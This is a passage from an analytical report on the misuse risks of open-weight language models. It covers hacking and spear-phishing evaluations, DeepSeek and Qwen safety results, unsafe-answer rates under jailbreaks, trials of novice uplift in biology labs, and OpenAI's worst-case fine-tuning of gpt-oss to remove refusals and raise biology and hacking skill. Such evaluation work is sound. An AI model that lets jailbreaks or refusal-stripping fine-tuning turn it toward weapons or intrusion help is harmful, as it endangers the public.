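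Neither model gained full control of any machine without failing at least one task. The machines averaged about 12 tasks each. If a model has a 43% chance of completing each task, and the chances are independent, it will complete all 12 less than once in 20,000 attempts. At 90% per task, it would succeed more than a quarter of the time. Autonomous intrusion could therefore look impossible for one generation of models and become practical after a few more improvements in reliability. An expert may also get some use from a model that fails whenever it works alone, because the expert can fill in the missing steps.

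These results fall far short of the automation that OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity requires. Shanghai AI Lab's later test supports this conclusion, since Llama 3.1 405B scored zero at attacking vulnerable computers. For comparison, Anthropic later reported that its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

### Phishing

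Writing a phishing message requires none of the technical steps these models failed at. For CyberSecEval 3, Wan and colleagues tested spear-phishing, in which the attacker tailors the approach to one person. A language model played the victim, with an invented job, interests and background. The model under test talked with this victim and tried to persuade it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. The Llama models were helpful-only versions, which do not refuse.

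Four people rated 10 conversations from each model, without knowing which model had produced them, on a scale where 1 meant "very poor", 2 "poor", 3 "intermediate" and 5 "excellent". GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53, so Llama was moderately persuasive at best. The gap of 0.28 between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo is small for a sample of 10 conversations per model.

A language model also scored 250 conversations per model, and its scores agreed well with the human ratings. It rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen2 was also an open-weight model, released by Alibaba a month before Llama 3.1, so the largest Llama was not the most persuasive open model in the test.

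The exercise used a simulated victim, who may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Wan and colleagues also had no messages written by human fraudsters for comparison. Their results show that open models could do the work, but not how much they would help a criminal. A skilled fraudster might mostly gain speed, while someone who writes badly in the victim's language could also produce better messages.

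Wan and colleagues argued that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the models already available to the public. This is a reasonable claim about marginal risk, but one of the models they compared Llama 3 with, Qwen2, is also open-weight. Both Llama 3 and Qwen2 could add to the risk compared with a world without language models. Wan and colleagues recommended monitoring and filtering as protections, but these only work when a company hosts Llama for its users.

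Phishing can also succeed with much lower-quality work than intrusion can. If a model writes to 10,000 people and only 1 in 200 falls for the message, the attacker still has 50 victims, and the 9,950 failures hardly matter. In a 12-step break-in, a single mistake can stop the attack unless someone skilled corrects it. By mid-2024, open models were therefore already usable for text-based fraud, while the evidence on autonomous intrusion consisted of failed attempts by models that nobody had fine-tuned for hacking. None of the tests included Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek V3, which were among the strongest open models of that year.

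## Qwen and DeepSeek releases at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's V3 were among the most capable models anyone could download. Both companies published long technical reports, mostly about training methods and general ability. Outside testers later examined DeepSeek's models for dangerous capabilities, but they usually tested versions newer than the December 2024 V3. Some of the most alarming results also concern how readily a model answers harmful questions rather than how much its answers help.

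### What the developers published

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has no section on safety. Its tests of the finished chatbot cover general knowledge, long documents, programming, mathematics and Chinese, and none measures how much the model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. One table gives V3 a "Safety" score of 87.0, but this measures how well the model recognises unsafe answers it is shown, not whether it would decline to write them.

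Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) summarizes its results in terms of general skills: language understanding, reasoning, mathematics, coding and agreement with human preferences. Alibaba trained the models on 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. The company cut back material from online shopping, social media and entertainment, and added more from technology, science and academic research. The report describes this filtering in terms of quality and balance, and does not mention removing hazardous biology or chemistry. In the last stage of training, Alibaba rewarded the models for several qualities, including harmlessness.

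General benchmark scores are therefore the main guide to what these models could do. The figures below come from DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and SimpleQA tests whether it can answer questions about obscure facts without multiple-choice options.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science) | SWE-bench Verified | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
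| Qwen2.5-72B (open, September 2024) | 49.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open, July 2024) | 51.1% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o (closed, May 2024) | 49.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open, December 2024) | 59.1% | 42.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed, October 2024) | 65.0% | 50.8% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open, January 2025) | 71.5% | 49.2% | 30.1% |
| OpenAI o1 (closed, December 2024) | 75.7% | 48.9% | 47.0% |

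DeepSeek-V3 fixed far more software faults than Llama 3.1 405B, so Llama's failures in Meta's hacking tests are weak evidence that V3 would have failed them too. The SimpleQA scores, however, suggest less dangerous capability. Qwen2.5-72B answered only 9.1% of those questions correctly, although a much smaller Qwen2.5 model had beaten human experts on the multiple-choice WMDP exam. The two tests cover different subjects, but the contrast suggests that these models could pick the right answer from a list far more often than they could produce one without a list, as someone planning an attack would need them to do.

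### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company made it. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had learned to predict text but had not yet been through training as a chatbot. It gave this model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek calculated an "advantage" for each solution:

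advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training then made solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which the example leaves out.)

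DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to copy at this stage. During training it began to write longer solutions, check its own steps and try other approaches. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore used example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

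R1 scored about 12 points higher than the V3 chatbot on GPQA Diamond. The questions have four options, so with the same correction for guessing used earlier for WMDP, the estimated share answered without guessing is about 45% for V3 and 62% for R1. The AIME score doubled, from 39.2% to 79.8%, while SimpleQA rose by only 5 points and SWE-bench Verified by 7. Reasoning training evidently helped much more with questions that can be worked out than with those that require recalling an obscure fact. For someone misusing the model, this probably helps more with fixing a failed experiment than with finding rare information.

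Shanghai AI Lab's laboratory tests, described earlier, fit this pattern. The updated R1 scored well above the updated V3 on both ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, and nearly matched the human experts on ProtocolQA. These are the clearest independent biology results for the two model lines. But the tested versions date from March and May 2025, and the updates may account for part of the gap between R1 and V3.

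DeepSeek concluded that models have substantial potential for complex reasoning before the kind of training used for R1 begins, and the formula above suggests why. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. V3-Base was available to download in December 2024, so anyone able to carry out the training could have reproduced much of what R1 could do.

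Few people could have repeated the training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the computing cost at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, but roughly 1,500 times the $200 that Gopal and colleagues spent removing Llama 2's refusals. A company or government could easily have paid that, but it would also have needed the method, which DeepSeek had not yet published in full, and staff who could run 512 specialised processors for more than a week.

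### Willingness to answer

DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 in a revision of the R1 paper, using data from April 2025, three months after the model's release. The assessment also covers V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, so it fills part of the gap left by the V3 report. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, illegal acts, harmful behaviour and ethics. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

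| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service. It searches users' questions for certain keywords, then has V3 review the conversations that contain them. The 85.9% figure is therefore the relevant one for the open weights, though it matters little once someone has trained the model to stop refusing.

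These percentages don't measure how useful the answers were. A reply can count as unsafe even if its facts are invented, and many of the questions had nothing to do with weapons, such as those about marriage and schoolwork in the ethics category. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter got a safety score of 35%. DeepSeek attributed this poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

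The paper's ethics statement warns that a jailbroken R1 could, for example, produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. This is plausible, but the safety tests did not measure it.

The US government found similarly weak refusals in R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the model with a common jailbreak. It responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 30 September 2025). CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so DeepSeek's filter was probably absent.

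### Amodei's remarks on biological weapons

The most widely repeated statement about DeepSeek and biological weapons came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor. In early February 2025, about two weeks after R1's release, he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that Anthropic had run its national security tests on DeepSeek's models. These tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks at all against producing such information.

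Amodei also said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." Amodei thought they might become so later that year or the next, and that DeepSeek should take the concern seriously.

"Worst" here refers to missing refusals. The remark does not establish whether DeepSeek's answers were correct and hard to find elsewhere, which would be a finding about ability, or whether the model simply tried to answer everything. Amodei gave no scores and did not name the version, so the result could apply to V3, R1 or both. His second statement, that current models were not dangerous, favours the milder reading, since he would hardly have said so if Anthropic had seen the model give a novice serious help.

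Amodei also had reasons to stress DeepSeek's faults, since Anthropic sells competing models and he argued in the same interview for tighter limits on AI chip exports to China. Those interests justify some caution about the word "worst", but they make his concession more credible because it went against them. The concession is still one expert's opinion based on unpublished results.

A researcher who had led OpenAI's work on tests for dangerous capabilities wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that companies' own testing teams had found earlier leading models, largely from Western companies, not capable enough for extreme harm. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains no such finding. The researcher was confident that people could no longer count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous, but treated a widely available "DeepSeek for bioweapons" as still to come.

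### CAISI's cyber tests

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models measured ability as well as refusals. It covered R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, but not the original V3 from December 2024. NIST's announcement mentions no test related to biological or chemical weapons, and neither subject is among the five areas NIST lists for CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

According to the announcement, the gap between DeepSeek and the best American model was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, gives scores for each model. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws. Cybench is the set of 40 competition puzzles of which Llama 3.1 405B had solved three. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

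| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 36.0% | 35.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | 36.7% | 40.0% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | 66.7% | 46.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 65.6% | 73.5% | 89.8% |

R1 scored about 2 points below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but 57 points below it on Cybench, so judging R1 by its exam results would have greatly overestimated its ability to hack. Its Cybench score of 16.7% corresponds to just under 7 of the 40 puzzles, about as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved in August 2024, although the two tests gave the models different tools and numbers of attempts. R1 does not seem to have cheated. When NIST checked the records of Cybench runs for answers copied from the internet, it found three cases for GPT-5 and none for R1 or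 Alibaba's QwQ.

The score may still understate what R1 could do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1, while CAISI measured 25.4%. DeepSeek had used scaffolding that took the model through a fixed series of steps, while CAISI ran it as an agent that chose its own actions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. An attacker who built better scaffolding around R1 might therefore have got better results than CAISI did in hacking too.

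CAISI's results are weaker evidence about the original V3. DeepSeek found that R1 was not hugely better than V3 at software engineering, because it had done little reasoning training on such tasks. V3 would therefore probably have scored low on the cyber tests too. The US Commerce Secretary presented DeepSeek's lag as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The lag is also mildly reassuring about misuse, since a model that fails at hacking tasks gives an attacker less help.

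### A cutoff one month later

On 31 December 2024, the strongest open model on most general tests was DeepSeek's V3, which performed in the same range as GPT-4o. By the end of January 2025 it was R1, which nearly matched o1. The case for calling open models safe depends heavily on comparing them with tested closed models, and for R1 the relevant comparison is o1. The planning trials at RAND, OpenAI and Meta are little help in judging R1, because they used earlier chatbots that lacked the kind of reasoning training o1 and R1 received.

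Open reasoning models already existed before 2025. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen2.5 family, in November 2024. However, there is little evidence about how capable it was. The QwQ scores on laboratory protocols given earlier are for the finished version of March 2025, and NIST does not specify which version of QwQ it ran on Cybench.

DeepSeek then showed that older models could be improved quickly. It fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama 3 series on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples produced with the help of its new models. It released the six fine-tuned models alongside R1 and reported that they reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions. By late January 2025, anyone could download the improved models and use them without doing any training.

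Moving the cutoff to the end of January 2025 would make a "no" harder to defend, because R1 was stronger at the kind of reasoning that laboratory troubleshooting needs. It would not clearly change the answer to "yes", since Amodei did not consider the models available at the time dangerous and R1 solved few of CAISI's hacking tasks.

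## The claim that Llama 3.1 could guide work on a live virus

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes the strongest published case that an open-weight model was already dangerous in 2024. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged that all three could guide a user through the task accurately. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed models, while Llama 3.1 405B was open-weight. Meta's trial of Llama 3.1 405B had found no significant uplift.

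RAND published the final version of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) on 31 December 2025. The paper concludes that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND's publicity about its own trial in early 2024 was much more reassuring.

Two studies published in February 2026 give some support to the paper's most disputed premise, that people without laboratory experience can manage with written guidance. But they also suggest that the models of 2024 were worse guides for beginners than Brent and McKelvey thought.

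### The argument

Brent and McKelvey's case has four steps:

1. Safety assessments assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. This barrier is overrated.
2. What a person needs in order to succeed at a technical project breaks down into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and words can describe these elements.
3. Models available in 2024 supply those words accurately.
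4. Assessments that found little risk therefore underestimated it. They also relied on benchmarks that overlook how much a model could help both beginners and people who already have skills.

The fourth step is aimed at reassuring reviews like that of Peppin and colleagues.

Much depends on what "tacit" means. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that matters to a technical project but is hard to put into words. Once someone puts it into words, it is no longer tacit. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi popularized the idea in the 1960s by arguing that scientists depend on learned practices and unwritten standards as well as explicit methods.

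With that definition, the second step is easy to accept for some kinds of tacit knowledge and hard to accept for others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds from earlier research. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that nobody has bothered to write down, "somatic" knowledge is skill of the hands and senses, and "communal" knowledge is spread across a group. A model can plausibly supply the weak kind. It can describe what healthy cells look like under a microscope, but a beginner still has to learn to recognise them by eye.

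Contrary to Brent and McKelvey, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University's international affairs journal, adds that a weapons project has to connect many stages and maintain a working organisation. A model's advice on one stage leaves most of that work undone.

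Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, accept that hands-on skill matters but think people overestimate how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They consider only this last skill a serious barrier, and suggest that some of it may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. This is a better argument against the tacit-knowledge barrier than the one about words, because it doesn't require text to replace practice.

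### The Norwegian case

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to the case and assert that the chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in working with animal viruses. They reason that if an untrained person could teach himself the harder task from text, others could teach themselves the easier one.

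The case refutes the claim that nobody can do such things without an apprenticeship. But it is a single success, chosen because it succeeded, and it doesn't show how many people have tried something similar and failed. The comparison of complexity is also doubtful, because a biological procedure with fewer steps could still be harder to get right. Cells can die or become contaminated for reasons a beginner may not notice until days later.

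Breivik's notes also describe repeatedly choosing between alternatives and solving unexpected problems. He seems to have gained practical skill by doing the work, which fits Jia and colleagues' account better than the idea that written guidance was enough.

A bigger difficulty for a paper about AI is that Breivik had no language model. He learned from online sources, so his case belongs in the internet-only baseline against which uplift is measured. It is a reason to think that untrained people are more dangerous than many experts assume, with or without a model, but it leaves open how much a model adds. Brent and McKelvey could reply that few people are as persistent as Breivik, and that a model that gathers the sources and helps with each problem would let less persistent people achieve the same result. That is plausible, and a controlled trial can test it.

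### What a dialogue can show

The third step depends on the dialogues with the three models. Brent is a molecular biologist, so he is qualified to judge whether a model's instructions are correct. But RAND's summary reports only the dialogues and a judgement of their accuracy. It mentions no comparison with people who had only the internet, and no one carrying out the work. According to the titles of both versions, models "increase" the risk. Showing this requires comparing the risk with and without the models, and the dialogues cover only the case with them.

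Unlike a beginner, an expert also knows which questions to ask, notices when an answer is incomplete and asks again. The influenza exercise with Llama 2 had the same problem when its researchers questioned the model themselves. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are therefore good evidence of what the three models could be led to say, but weaker evidence of what a novice would have learned from them.

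Their verdict is also hard to square with Llama 3.1's poor score at finding mistakes planted in laboratory procedures. Both results can be right, because a model may recite a well-documented procedure correctly and still be poor at spotting what has gone wrong with it. But a beginner needs help with both the procedure and the troubleshooting.

Brent and McKelvey reached the same verdict for all three models, so their findings do not suggest that Llama 3.1 added much danger when ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already available. If they are right, the closed models' safeguards did not prevent accurate guidance either. Their claim is more troubling when the baseline is a world without language models, and the lack of a comparison group matters most there.

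Experts also overestimated how well beginners would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial described below. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with language models as well. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the other forecasters is uncertain, but people who find a procedure easy may well overestimate how much clear instructions help someone who has never done it.

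### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested the tacit-knowledge premise directly. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

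The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. This makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models than a trial of chatbots likely to block questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

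| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

For the core tasks together, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

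People with models did slightly better on the more sensitive measures. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who reached a late step had also reached the earlier ones. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely provided a modest benefit, though the data are also consistent with no benefit and not with a fivefold increase.

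Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result similarly, as a positive trend without a significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

The internet-only group's results are at least as relevant to Brent and McKelvey's first step as the other group's. More than half of those novices learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. A few also finished all three core tasks. Tacit knowledge is evidently not an absolute barrier, at least in a fully equipped laboratory. But these novices had no language model, so their results support the first step but not the claim about AI.

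### Large gains on paper

The second study gave a very different result. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with language models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding or design task each, either with language models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

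| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench (one coding task) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues write that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the study reports. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

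The comparison with experts is less reliable. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, and on a fourth test, of molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. All the results on the written questions came from only ten novices, and some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners.

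Long-Form Virology was the one test on which the models gave no measurable help. It is also the most relevant to Brent and McKelvey's claim, because it concerns designing work to produce a virus from its genetic material. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because every participant had been given the key scientific paper and so didn't have to search for the information. If so, much of the models' help to novices on the other tests may have been in finding the right information. But this explanation is a guess. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused, which could have reduced any benefit.

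### Why the bench results were smaller

Part of the difference is statistical. Zhang and colleagues could score many answers from each of the ten people, while the main outcome in the laboratory trial depended on nine successes among 153. But even allowing for wide uncertainty, the laboratory estimate of 1.4 is well below 3.5, and several features of the work probably contributed to the gap.

A written test ends when the participant gives an answer, but in the laboratory a person has to get the right advice, recognise that it is right, carry it out and then repeat this for the next step. Novices were weak at recognising the right advice even on paper. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with the models' help, while a model working alone scored 49.2%, so they had access to better answers than the ones they gave.

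Some of the laboratory work was also hard to convey in text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with the models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models more or uploaded more photographs were not more successful at cell culture.

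Wrong advice also seems to have mattered a good deal. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of components and method that a person can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as choosing the right components, but many of them had asked for several components at once and then used the wrong ones.

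By the new count, 60 people requested materials, 33 used the right components in their final attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded. The laboratory success rate is 21% if the 12 successes are divided by the original 56, but 41% if they are divided by the 29, which makes manual skill look like a much smaller obstacle. The 41% figure may be too high as an estimate for everyone, since people who made the right choices on the computer were probably also more careful in the laboratory.

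This reanalysis supports the first step of Brent and McKelvey's argument but weakens the third. It suggests that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than the headline result implied, but it also found that the leading models of mid-2025 often gave beginners wrong advice on a part of the job that involved only words and sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models handled poorly written questions much worse than the models of 2026 do. Novices would often have run into this weakness, while an expert like Brent rarely would have.

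Brent and McKelvey have some good replies. They are concerned about motivated users, whereas Active Site's participants were paid by the hour and not allowed to study the tasks at home. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks. A small average benefit could also matter if enough people tried, because only one of them has to succeed. But more time and motivation would also help people who have only the internet, so the gap between the groups might not grow. The trial also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and by testing the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

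In a METR (2026) commentary, one of the people who ran the trial takes seriously the possibility that it underestimated the risk. A trial measures the model together with its user's ability to get help from it, and people may need months to learn how to use a new model well or to build tools around it. The commentary still concludes that the result points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. Among the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 also fell, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

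### What follows for Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B was a year older than most of the models in these studies and clearly weaker at laboratory troubleshooting. If Claude Opus 4 and o3, running without their filters, gave novices at most a modest advantage in lab work, Llama 3.1 very probably gave them less. It may even have slowed some of them down, since a weaker model makes more of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Removing Llama's refusals would change little, because filters did not limit the models in the trial.

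Llama 3.1's effect on written work could have been larger. Novices with only the internet answered about one in twenty of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly, so even a mediocre assistant had plenty of room to help. Llama 3.1 might well have given real uplift on some of those tests. But by mid-2025 closed models would have helped a novice at least as much, and their safeguards were little obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants who had models reported no difficulty getting past them.

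Neither study covers people who already have laboratory training, a group that Brent and McKelvey complain assessments overlook. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and follow a correct one, so the problems that held novices back would matter less. But trained biologists also need less help, and no published trial has measured how much Llama 3.1 would have improved their chance of success in a laboratory.

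Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so no company is likely to run one before every release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, reasoning that a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a trial turns out badly. METR notes that this does not work for irreversible releases. Llama 3.1 had been available for anyone to download for almost 19 months when Active Site published its results in February 2026.

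## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and what earlier tests left out

Most of the assessments from 2023 and 2024 tested an open model either as its developer had released it or with its refusals removed. Neither kind of test shows what a skilled group could achieve by training the model further. OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight reasoning models it released on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Overall, the copies still scored below o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model of April 2025.

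This was the first full worst-case test a developer had published for an open release. Wallace called it a "first of its kind safety analysis", Infosecurity Magazine reported. The extra training added little to gpt-oss in several areas, but earlier assessments may still have missed something by leaving it out, because the open models they tested lacked a kind of training that OpenAI had already given gpt-oss.

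### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then acted as this attacker, using the company's most effective training methods.

The attacker could spend roughly as much on altering gpt-oss-120b as its original training run cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Few would-be attackers have that much money or skill, but one group that did could share the altered weights with everyone else.

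OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning, the general method behind DeepSeek's R1. They first reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment the model kept its score on general science questions.

They then made one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web, answer biology questions, including those in the public WMDP exam, and find errors planted in laboratory procedures. The researchers had added the procedures because early tests showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

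### Results in biology

The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b at each stage. The tacit knowledge test is a multiple-choice exam on facts that are hard to find without working in the field. The long-form questions cover the steps in making a biological weapon. ProtocolQA is a harder version of the test described earlier, without answer options. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures that experts wrote from their own laboratory work.

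| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 68.0% | 0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Web browsing added | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Biology training added | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Expert baseline | 80% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The model's scores come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary of the paper. The summary's figures for o3 conflict with the paper's text, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Wallace and colleagues wrote that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, and the pattern of scores matches this.

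The released model declined to answer any of the long-form questions, so the rise from 0% to 62.5% came entirely from removing refusals. The final score of 71.5% is more than three times the expert baseline, but this ratio doesn't measure how useful gpt-oss would be to an attacker compared with an expert. Another language model graded the answers against a list of expected points, and chatbots are good at writing long answers that cover many points.

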